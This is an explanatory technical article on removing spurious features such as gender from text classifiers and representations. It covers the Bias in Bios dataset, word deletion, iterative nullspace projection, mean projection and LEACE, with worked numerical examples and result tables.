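# Why removing a spurious feature usually removes only part of its effect

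## What removing a feature means and how to count what is left

A spurious feature is a property that predicts the right answer in a model's training data even though the task is not about that property. For example, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) lists image classifiers that rely on texture instead of shape, or on the background of a photograph instead of the object in front of it. A model that relies on the background does well when objects appear against their usual backgrounds, but badly when they don't. Researchers therefore try to remove the feature from a model that has already learned it. Their methods usually shrink the feature's effect on the model's answers but rarely eliminate it, and several quite different mechanisms could account for what remains.

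Much of this research uses *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 short online biographies from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography opens with a sentence stating the person's profession, which supplies the label. A classifier gets only the rest of the text, typically about seventy words, and has to pick one of 28 professions. The classes are uneven, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. Gender comes from the pronouns in the text, so it has only two values, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call a simplification.

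Gender is the unwanted cue here. Only 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data are women, so the word "she" is statistical evidence against "surgeon", even though it doesn't describe what the person does at work.

### The gap between men and women

The true positive rate (TPR) for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. The TPR gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men. One of the classifiers in *Bias in Bios* correctly labelled 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points. If a recruiter used it to find surgeons, women would make up 11.6 percent of the surgeons it correctly labelled, compared with 14.6 percent of all the surgeons in the data.

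With 28 professions there are 28 gaps, and positive and negative gaps cancel in a plain average. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, instead used the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Suppose three professions have gaps of −0.20, +0.10 and +0.10. Their average is zero, but their root mean square is √((0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3) = √0.02, or about 0.14. Romanov and colleagues chose this measure because squaring also gives larger gaps more weight.

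The gap persists in models newer than those of 2019. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.1, a large language model from Meta, on a light version of the dataset. Overall, the true positive rates for men and women differed by about 6 points, but the root mean square of the gap across professions was 28.5 points. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) isolated the effect of first names by putting different names into the same biography. Llama-3.1-8B tended to miss pastors with strongly feminine names and dietitians with masculine ones.

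De-Arteaga and colleagues also report a correlation, across the 28 professions, between the TPR gap and the share of women in the profession. A value near 1 means that the classifier is consistently better at recognising whichever gender already dominates a profession. The correlation describes the pattern of the gaps but not their size, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) therefore reports the summed gaps next to the correlation.

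### Deleting names and pronouns

The simplest way to remove gender from a biography is to delete the words that state it. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name, the gendered pronouns, such as "he" and "herself", and the titles "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They then trained three kinds of classifier on the shortened texts. The first used a bag of words, which records only which words occur. The second used an average of word vectors, which are ready-made lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The third was a recurrent network, which reads the words in order.

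| Input to the classifier | Correlation, names and pronouns kept | Correlation, names and pronouns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The deletion did some good, because the gaps became smaller and accuracy hardly changed. But for word vectors, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women was still 0.71 afterward. Whether that is a small fall depends on the scale. The correlation fell by 17 percent, but its square, which measures how much of the variation in gaps is associated with the share of women, fell by about 32 percent.

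This is surprising because the classifiers had relied on names and pronouns. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped the other gendered words for their opposites, and changed nothing else, the word-vector classifier's prediction changed for 12.2 percent of the biographies, compared with 5.5 percent for the bag of words and 4.6 percent for the recurrent network.

The shortened texts must therefore still contain other clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from these texts, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 professions, so guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words classifier reached 65.5 percent and the recurrent network 68.2 percent. The words that most helped the network were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When the network had to predict professions, it also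 put more weight on "women" without names and pronouns than with them. One could delete those five words too, but so many words correlate slightly with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete them all.

A similar pattern appears in other kinds of text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender remained strongly recoverable after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. The clues came from a small, stable set of ordinary words, including "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented). In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) neutralised names, pronouns and kinship terms in 8,992 letters for medical residents and still predicted gender with up to 68 percent accuracy. This result is weaker evidence than it looks,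 because 69 percent of the letters were about men, so always answering "male" would be at least as accurate. *Bias in Bios* doesn't have this problem because its sample is balanced.

### Inside the model

Deletion from the text works on the input. Most removal methods work further in, and they need a few terms.

A neural network turns a biography into a long list of numbers, and computes a new list at each layer. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the biography there. This representation is a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction in that space can combine several axes. For example, "more likely a woman" might correspond to a small rise in the fourth number together with a fall in the ninetieth. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum measures how far the point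 lies along one direction.

Linear classifiers have two easily confused roles, as probes and as readouts. A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as gender, from the representation. If it succeeds, the representation contains information about that property. The readout is the part of the model that turns the representation into an answer, such as a profession. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, write the whole model as f(x) = W · enc(x), where the encoder "enc" produces the representation of a text x and the last layer W is the readout.

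Ablation means replacing the activity of a direction or a component with a neutral value and observing the output. Suppose a representation is two numbers, (3, 2), and the first axis carries gender. Setting that axis to zero gives (0, 2). If that axis averages 1 over all biographies, setting it to the average gives (1, 2). Researchers differ on what counts as neutral. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders, which are models that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few learned features, and it sets the features related to gender to zero. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) works with images and replaces the activity with the values that the same network computes for a matching picture without the cue.

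After such an edit, the researcher can either freeze the readout, keeping its old weights, or refit it by training it again on the edited representations. Ravfogel and colleagues remove one direction after another with iterative nullspace projection, then refit the readout because the edit may have made the old weights less suitable for the main task. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) remove all linear traces in a single step. They measured the TPR gap on the biographies with both readouts and found it much larger with the refitted one.

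"Removing gender" can therefore mean removing the words from the input, removing the information from the representation, or stopping the model from using the information. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The 68.2 percent accuracy on shortened biographies shows that gender information remains after the words are removed. Information can also be present but unused, as when a readout gives zero weight to the gender direction, no matter how well a probe can find it. For visual cues, Wang and Lu distinguish between "no longer visible" and "no longer relied upon".

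It is safer to infer from a feature's absence that the model does not use it because, as Belrose and colleagues point out, a model cannot use what its representation does not contain. If no classifier of a certain family can predict gender better than a constant guess, then a readout from that family cannot use gender either. But the family has to be as capable as the part of the model that follows the edit. A linear probe at chance level is reassuring when only a single linear readout follows, but much less so when ten nonlinear layers do.

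The TPR gap also doesn't detect every use of a feature. In *Bias in Bios*, the recurrent network put some weight on the word "women" even for professions with little or no gap. It may have used gender to distinguish similar professions, such as physician and surgeon, without being less accurate for either gender.

### The fraction removed

To compare methods, one needs to know how much of the effect an edit took away relative to how much there was to take:

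fraction removed = (effect before − effect after) / (effect before − effect under complete removal)

The effect can be the root-mean-square TPR gap or any other measure of the feature's influence on the output. Suppose the gap is 0.20 before the edit and 0.10 after it, and that a model with no access to gender would show a gap of 0.05. The fraction removed is 0.10 / 0.15, or 67 percent. Assuming that complete removal gives a gap of zero would lower this figure to 50 percent. If complete removal would instead leave a gap of 0.10, the edit has removed all of the effect that can be removed.

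Both *SAEBench* and *Inference Dynamics* use ratios of this form. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. They ablate the gender features, test the classifier on a balanced set, and divide the gain in accuracy by the gain from a classifier trained directly on profession. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu divide the change in the predicted class's score after an internal edit by the change after removing the cue from the image.

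The last term of the formula is hard to measure for biographies. An image researcher can paste the same bird onto another background, but nobody can obtain the biography that a particular female surgeon would have had as a man, and swapping the pronouns does not produce it. There are two reasons to expect the term to be above zero. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, men and women in the same profession may write about themselves differently, or they may specialise in different things. If female surgeons more often work in a field whose vocabulary resembles that of general physicians, a classifier will miss more of them even if it has no information about gender.

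The other reason is sampling noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of differences between groups are too high on average, because random error in each group's rate adds to the apparent spread. Noise inflates squared gaps in the same way. If a profession has 100 women and 100 men in the test set and a true rate of 75 percent for both, each measured rate has a sampling variance of 0.75 × 0.25 / 100, or about 0.0019. The difference between the two rates has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is about 0.06. A set of professions of this size would show a root-mean-square gap of around 6 points even if there were no real gap. The full *Bias in Bios* test set has 99,335 biographies, which keeps the noise low for most professions, but only about 350 are of rappers. The 28.5 points for Llama-3.1 come from a reduced dataset,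 and noise may account for some of them.

Ravfogel and colleagues report their results as percentage reductions in the gap, which implicitly assumes that complete removal would bring it to zero. If some gap would remain even after complete removal, these percentages understate how much the method removed.

### Three candidate explanations

One possibility is that the model stores the feature in many places or forms, and the edit reaches only some of them. Gender might survive in words like "husband", in a pattern that no linear classifier can detect, or in copies at other layers. If so, a more thorough edit should leave a smaller remainder, even if nobody changes the weights afterwards.

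Another explanation is that the model starts using the feature again. A refitted readout can learn to use whatever traces of the feature remain, and other components may change their output in response to an ablation, even without training. If so, the remaining effect should shrink when the researcher freezes the readout or holds the other components at their values from before the ablation.

The measured remainder may also be misleading because the floor lies above zero, the test set is too small, or the probe used to check the removal was too weak. In that case, a better measurement would change the size of the remainder without changing the model.

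The correlation of 0.71 from *Bias in Bios* is compatible with all of these. "Husband" and "mother" were still in the text. The classifiers were trained on the shortened biographies, so they could put weight on such words, and the recurrent network did. There is no figure for the correlation that a classifier without any access to gender would have shown on the same people.

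## Removing one direction at a time

Deleting pronouns from a biography leaves gendered words such as "husband" and "mother" in place. Editing the vector that represents the text could remove the effect of all these words at once, if they all shift it in the same direction. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried this on word vectors in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*.

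### The he–she direction

The vectors had 300 numbers per word and came from word2vec, a program that learned them from which words appeared near each other in Google News articles. Differences between such vectors often carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can solve analogies. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

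The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" is an obvious candidate for a gender direction, but any one pair is noisy ("man", for example, can also be a verb or an exclamation). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences between ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John", and computed their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. They then subtracted each gender-neutral word's component along this direction and rescaled the vector to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component.

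To test the result, they generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and showed them to crowd workers. Most workers found a gender stereotype in 19 percent of the analogies before the edit and 6 percent afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* computes the same kind of direction for current language models from nine word pairs, although two components seem to capture gender better in Mistral-7B.

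Gonen and Goldberg (*Lipstick on a Pig*, 2019) objected that the method removes bias mainly by its own definition of bias. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and clustered the edited vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters still matched the words' original gender lean 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across professions, the correlation between a word's original lean and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

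The neighbours hardly moved because the gender direction contributes little to the similarity between typical occupation words. The similarity of two word vectors is their inner product, which is the sum of a part along the gender direction and a part from everything else. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupation words have an average gender component of 0.08 in absolute value. If two words have components of that size with the same sign, the gender direction adds only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity, on a scale where identical words score 1.

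Bolukbasi and colleagues described "indirect bias", such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football". But their measure of it counts only similarity along the gender direction, so it automatically drops to zero once that direction is removed.

But some of the clustering comes from related meanings rather than leftover gender bias. "Nurse" and "caregiver", for example, would probably be neighbours even in vectors that had never encoded gender. As with the TPR gap, nobody knows what the measure would be after complete removal.

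### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the directions should come from data instead of from hand-picked word pairs. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows for a binary property such as gender:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every representation x with x − (w · x)w, which has no component along w.
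3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

Step 2 multiplies each point by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. When w = (1, 0), this sets the first coordinate to zero, turning (3, 2) into (0, 2). In general, P moves every point to the nearest point in the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of points x for which w · x = 0. The old classifier then gives everyone the same score and can no longer predict gender, but a new classifier may still be able to predict it from other directions.

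Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. With a convex loss and weights that start at zero, training by gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training points to the weights. Those points no longer have any component along the old directions, so the new weights don't either. After n rounds the whole edit is therefore

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

and the representation has lost n dimensions, one per round. BERT, an early language model from Google, represents a text with 768 numbers, so 300 rounds leave 468 dimensions.

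Properties with more classes take more projections to remove, because the classifier has a weight vector for each class. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) needed 779 projections to remove 41 types of grammatical relation from BERT with INLP. They found that the same number of random projections hurt the model's word predictions more than INLP's did. They also note that INLP remains popular despite newer alternatives.

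The stopping rule in step 4 needs fresh data. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) applied INLP to whole datasets and then tested new classifiers by cross-validation on the same examples. After a few rounds, their accuracy fell far below chance. Johansson proves why this happens in a simpler variant that makes the averages of the two classes equal. Holding out one example moves the average of its class away from it, so the example is closer to the average of the wrong class. Low accuracy on the data used for fitting is therefore poor evidence that the property is gone from new examples.

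### Why one round is not enough

A small example shows how gender can survive the removal of the very direction that best predicts it. Suppose each person's representation has two numbers. Men average (0, 0) and women average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each gender, both numbers have variance 2 and their covariance is 1:

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The second number has the same average for men and women, so by itself it says nothing about gender. It is still useful to a classifier because it rises and falls with the first. If both numbers are high, the first is probably high for some reason other than gender, and subtracting part of the second cancels some of this noise. For normally distributed groups with the same covariance, the best linear classifier has weights

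Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2/3, −1/3)

which point along (2, −1).

INLP now removes this direction. The component of the mean difference along (2, −1) is (0.8, −0.4), and subtracting it from (1, 0) leaves (0.2, 0.4). That vector has length √(0.04 + 0.16), or about 0.45, so about 45 percent of the distance between the average man and the average woman remains. The average difference in the second number was zero before and is now 0.4, larger than the 0.2 left in the first.

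With equal numbers of men and women, the first classifier would be right 65.8 percent of the time and the second 55.3 percent, so one round removes about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. A second round removes the rest, but it also removes the last dimension, which moves everyone to (0, 0). Removing the mean difference would have made the groups indistinguishable in one step and left each person's second number unchanged.

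INLP behaves this way because it looks for the direction that best predicts the property. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) contrasts this with a two-player game, in which one player chooses what to remove so that the other's best classifier does as badly as possible. INLP solves only the classifier's half of that game. The difference also matters in practice. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) found that, for grammatical gender in three language models, a direction computed from class averages worked better than directions from two kinds of trained classifier.

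### Results on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, another set of 300-number word vectors. They used the he–she direction only to label words, choosing the 7,500 most male-leaning, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier could tell the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones with 100 percent accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3 percent, no better than chance.

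They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, which were the differences between the word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. Accuracy fell to 54.4 percent with the learned directions but only to 80.7 percent with the hand-picked ones. In the blog post *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar add that removing the first learned direction alone lowered accuracy to 86 percent, whereas removing three hand-picked directions, including he–she, left it at 98.7 percent. The he–she direction had defined the labels, yet they could still be predicted after its removal, so words at its two extremes evidently differ in many other ways as well.

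The comparison may make INLP look better than it is, though. Its classifier had three weight vectors, one each for male, female and neutral words, so ten rounds could have removed up to thirty directions.

INLP also did well on a clustering test like the one the he–she method had failed, reducing the overlap between clusters and gender from 100 percent to 0.31 percent. But the correlation in the neighbour-based measure fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Part of the remaining correlation may reflect ordinary meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" can still count as male-leaning just because it is close to other science words that used to lean male. Some gender information certainly survived, however, since a small nonlinear network could still recover the labels with 85 percent accuracy.

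### Results on classifiers

For a classifier, the test of a removal is whether its answers change. In all the results below, Ravfogel and colleagues left the trained encoder unchanged, applied the projection to its output and refitted the readout. On their code page, *nullspace projection*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues likewise tell users of the BERT projection to retrain the layer that follows it. They also urge users not to treat the edited vectors as gender-neutral.

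For these experiments, they changed the algorithm so that each round trained the gender classifier on the biographies of a single profession, chosen at random. They did this because the TPR gap compares men and women within a profession, and gender might be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses.

For *Bias in Bios*, they tried a bag of words, summed word vectors and BERT:

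| Input | Rounds | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Reduction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 0.203 | 0.124 | 39% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Word vectors | 150 | 0.184 | 0.089 | 52% | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| BERT | 300 | 0.184 | 0.095 | 48% | 80.9% | 75.2% |

The gaps are root mean squares across the 28 professions. With word vectors and BERT, INLP removed about half of the gap, and accuracy fell by five or six points. With bag-of-words features, it removed less of the gap, and accuracy rose slightly. For word vectors, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.896 to 0.425. That is well below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues got by deleting names and pronouns, even though INLP left those words in the text.

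The bag of words may have done worst partly because it had the fewest rounds. Its 100 rounds average fewer than four for each of the 28 professions, compared with almost eleven for BERT. The ranking of the other two inputs is less certain, because *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports somewhat different gaps for the same experiment. Those gaps amount to reductions of 39 percent for the bag of words, 40 percent for word vectors and 58 percent for BERT.

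In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how strongly the unwanted property correlated with the label. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the unwanted property was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. Both dialects and both sentiments were equally common overall, but at a ratio of 0.8, for instance, 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African American English. The encoder was DeepMoji, a network trained on millions of tweets to predict emojis.

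| Ratio | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Reduction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 24% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 37% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 67% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

At a ratio of 0.5, dialect is uncorrelated with sentiment in the training data, yet the gap was already 0.19. Something other than the spurious correlation must have produced that gap, perhaps an encoder that represents one dialect better than the other. If complete removal would leave a gap of 0.19, INLP removed 0.07 / 0.10, or 70 percent, of the spurious correlation's effect at a ratio of 0.6, and 74 percent at 0.7. These fractions are much higher than the 24 and 37 percent in the table. They are also closer together, so INLP may not work much better when the model relies more on dialect.

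At 0.8 the same calculation gives 0.30 / 0.26, or 115 percent, so 0.19 cannot be the right floor there. One possible explanation is the loss of accuracy, since a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap, and this one had moved a good way towards guessing. The number of rounds controls the trade-off between the gap and accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, at this ratio, the first 180 rounds shrank the gap greatly and barely affected accuracy, while further rounds reduced both more sharply.

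### How many directions gender takes up

Ravfogel and colleagues think so many rounds are needed because the representation encodes gender in "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. They attribute the failure of earlier methods to removing only one or a few of these directions. On this account, the gender information left after removing the he–she direction lies in all the other directions.

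Some of the learned directions look like separate aspects of gender. For the biographies, Ravfogel and Elazar listed the words closest to each of the first fifteen directions. The first seems to capture pronouns, and the third captures first names and other gendered words. Others are harder to interpret, such as one that links "manufacturer" and "specifications" to men. These could reflect real differences between men's and women's biographies or chance patterns in the data.

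How well removing one direction works may also depend on the feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studied five reward models, which score answers to help train language models. Removing a single direction greatly reduced the models' biases about answer length and expressions of uncertainty. Their biases toward flattering answers and toward the style of a particular language model were harder to reduce this way.

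The number of rounds is an unreliable count of directions, since the two-number example took two rounds to remove a difference that lay along one line. A better test is whether a single projection can reduce a linear classifier to guessing, which should be impossible if gender information really spans dozens of directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reduced accuracy on the GloVe words to 50.6 percent with one projection, while INLP needed 14 rounds.

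## Removing all linear traces in one step

Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed only one projection because they chose its direction differently. They removed the direction between the average female-leaning and the average male-leaning word vector, a method they call mean projection. They found that it works well on real data, but they did not prove that it leaves a linear classifier nothing to use. Belrose and colleagues proved this in *LEACE*. Whether a linear classifier can learn anything about a property depends only on the class averages, so there is no need to train one classifier after another.

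### Equal averages

A linear predictor turns a representation x into scores b + Wx, one for each class, and a loss function L penalizes the scores given the true class. A representation linearly guards a property if, for every loss that is convex in the scores, no choice of b and W achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which ignores x. Convex means that the loss at the average of two sets of scores never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

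Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation linearly guards a property exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. One direction of the proof is short. Suppose that the class means are equal, and take any linear predictor:

1. Among the examples of class z, the average loss is at least the loss at their average score. This is Jensen's inequality for convex functions.
2. The average score of the class is b + W·E[X | z], because the average of a linear function is the function of the average.
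3. All classes have the same mean, so these scores equal b + W·E[X] for every class.

In symbols:

E[L(b + WX, z) | z] ≥ L(b + W·E[X | z], z) = L(b + W·E[X], z)

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess. Every linear predictor therefore does at least as badly as some constant guess.

Conversely, if the mean of any class differs from the mean of the rest of the examples, the best constant guess under cross-entropy is not the best linear predictor. Changing one weight slightly from that guess changes the loss at a rate proportional to the difference between the two means, so a small step in the right direction lowers the loss.

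Equal means are the same thing as zero covariance between the representation and the label. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. Then, for the i-th number in the representation,

Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p) × (average of Xᵢ among women − average of Xᵢ among men)

This is zero exactly when the two averages agree.

The theorem is about losses, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose ten men have the value 0, while nine women have the value 1 and the tenth has −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, gives everyone the same score. But the rule "above 0.5 means a woman" classifies 19 of the 20 people correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out this weakness of means and propose a version of mean projection that uses a multidimensional median, which a few outliers cannot shift far. This median takes a lot of computation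 in hundreds of dimensions, and they recommend ordinary mean projection in practice.

### The smallest edit that works

Write c for the vector of covariances between the representation and gender. An edit that multiplies each representation by a matrix P and adds a constant makes the class means equal exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the one that maps everybody to zero. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit of this form with the smallest mean squared distance between the old and new representations. It has three steps:

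1. Whiten the data. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by V = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. Every number now has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.
2. Project. Remove the component along Vc, the direction in which the whitened data covary with gender.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by V⁻¹ and add the mean back.

Together these steps give

r(x) = x − V⁻¹QV(x − μ)

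where Q is the matrix that picks out the component along Vc. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

The method whitens the data because the numbers in a representation are usually correlated. If one is removed, it can be partly reconstructed from the others, and an edit that ignores this discards more than necessary. In whitened data, perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, so this reconstruction isn't possible and an ordinary projection is the smallest edit.

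For a binary property, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Take two numbers that average zero over everybody, with covariance matrix Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and covariance with gender c = (0.2, 0). With equal numbers of men and women, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so women average 0.8 more than men on the first number and the same on the second. Here cᵀΣ⁻¹ points along (2, −1), the fraction comes to 5(x₁ − x₂/2), and LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first number:

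(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

The first number is now the best linear guess one could make from the second. The second number has the same average for men and women, so the guess does too.

For example, whitening moves the point (3, 2) to about (1.94, 0.94), the projection takes it to about (0.37, 1.37), and unwhitening brings it to (1, 2). The mean squared change over everybody is the variance of x₁ − x₂/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Deleting the first number instead would give a mean squared change of 2, its whole variance.

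| Edit | (3, 2) becomes | Do men and women still differ on average? | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.4, 2.8) | Yes | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | No | 4 |
| Mean projection | (0, 2) | No | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 2) | No | 1.5 |

INLP and LEACE both use (2, −1), the direction that best predicts gender. INLP measures how far a point lies along (2, −1) and moves it back along the same direction. LEACE takes the same measurement but moves the point along (1, 0), the direction in which the averages differ. LEACE's move is called an oblique projection.

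The edit could be far smaller if we knew each person's gender when applying it. Belrose and colleagues also derive the best edit for that case, which shifts each class by a constant. In the example, it lowers the first number by 0.4 for women and raises it by 0.4 for men, a mean squared change of 0.16. But it requires a gender label for every new biography, whereas ordinary LEACE requires labels only for fitting.

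### What the smallest edit can still damage

Even the smallest edit that removes all linear traces of a feature may also remove information one wanted to keep. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that when the directions of two features have inner product ρ, projecting out one shrinks the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, so at ρ = 0.9 only 44 percent is left. Another linear map could keep the second feature intact, but it would have to amplify some other part of the representation by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), here about 2.3. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses this side effect as a measurement, erasing one property with LEACE and recording how much harder it becomes to predict another.

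Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues erased a property at every layer of a language model, the representations sometimes grew without limit at particular layers. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. The blend still equalises the class means, because both projections do.

LEACE removes even very small covariances with the feature being erased. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example, where the feature is a vector with as many numbers as the representation. The covariance matrix between the two is invertible, though some of the covariances are small, so exact LEACE sets the entire representation to zero. A binary property cannot cause this much damage, because its covariance with the representation is a single vector and LEACE removes only one dimension.

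### Steering vectors and adversaries

Activation steering can make nearly the same edit as LEACE. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its representations as it runs, often the mean difference s between examples with and without some concept. To erase the concept, one scales s to length 1 and subtracts each representation's component along it, giving h − (h · s)s. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that this edit is identical to LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance. Whitening then does nothing, and c is p(1 − p) times the mean difference, so c and s point in the same direction. On other data, the edit still makes the class means equal, but it changes the representations more than necessary, as mean projection does in the table.

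The result does not extend to subtracting the same fixed vector from every representation. This shifts all the class means by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change and a newly trained linear classifier would predict the concept as well as before.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* finds the direction through a two-player game in which one player chooses an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions, and the other fits the best linear classifier to what is left. For squared error, the exact solution is to remove the direction c. For classification, there is no formula, and improving the projection gradually is awkward because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. The paper's method, RLACE, therefore lets the first player remove directions partially, as long as the removed fractions add up to k. The players take turns making gradient steps,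 and the result is close to a projection. On BERT representations of the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that RLACE came close to perfect erasure, while LEACE achieved it about a hundred times faster.

The usual adversarial approach, which trains the whole network against a gender classifier, did much worse. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, the adversary's accuracy fell almost to chance during training, but new classifiers then predicted gender from the same representations with 99 percent accuracy. The training had worked against only one classifier, whereas making the class means equal prevents every linear predictor with a convex loss from detecting gender.

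### Do many rounds mean many directions?

Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from INLP's many rounds that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The theorem undercuts this inference, because removing one well-chosen direction is always enough to remove all linear traces of a binary property, and k − 1 directions are always enough for a property with k classes. If INLP needs more, the reason is how it chooses them. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain the problem for support vector machines, the classifiers that INLP often uses. A support vector machine separates two groups by the widest possible gap, so its direction depends on the outermost points and hardly at all on the many interior points, which largely determine the mean.

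Three comparisons show how large the difference can be. The area under the curve (AUC) in the last row is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Property | Targeted method | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in biographies (BERT) | RLACE, 1 dimension: 52.5% accuracy | 1 dimension: 99.0%; 100 dimensions: 53.2% |
| Part of speech (BERT) | LEACE, 17 dimensions: no better than guessing | 360 dimensions: still better than guessing |
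| Correctness of an answer (five language models) | RLACE, 1 dimension: AUC 0.48 to 0.51 | 32 rounds: AUC 0.58 to 0.75 |

Always guessing the majority gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time. INLP and RLACE both reduced accuracy at predicting gender to that level. Removing INLP's hundred dimensions also lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 79.1 to 71.9 percent, while removing RLACE's single dimension lowered it only to 78.9 percent.

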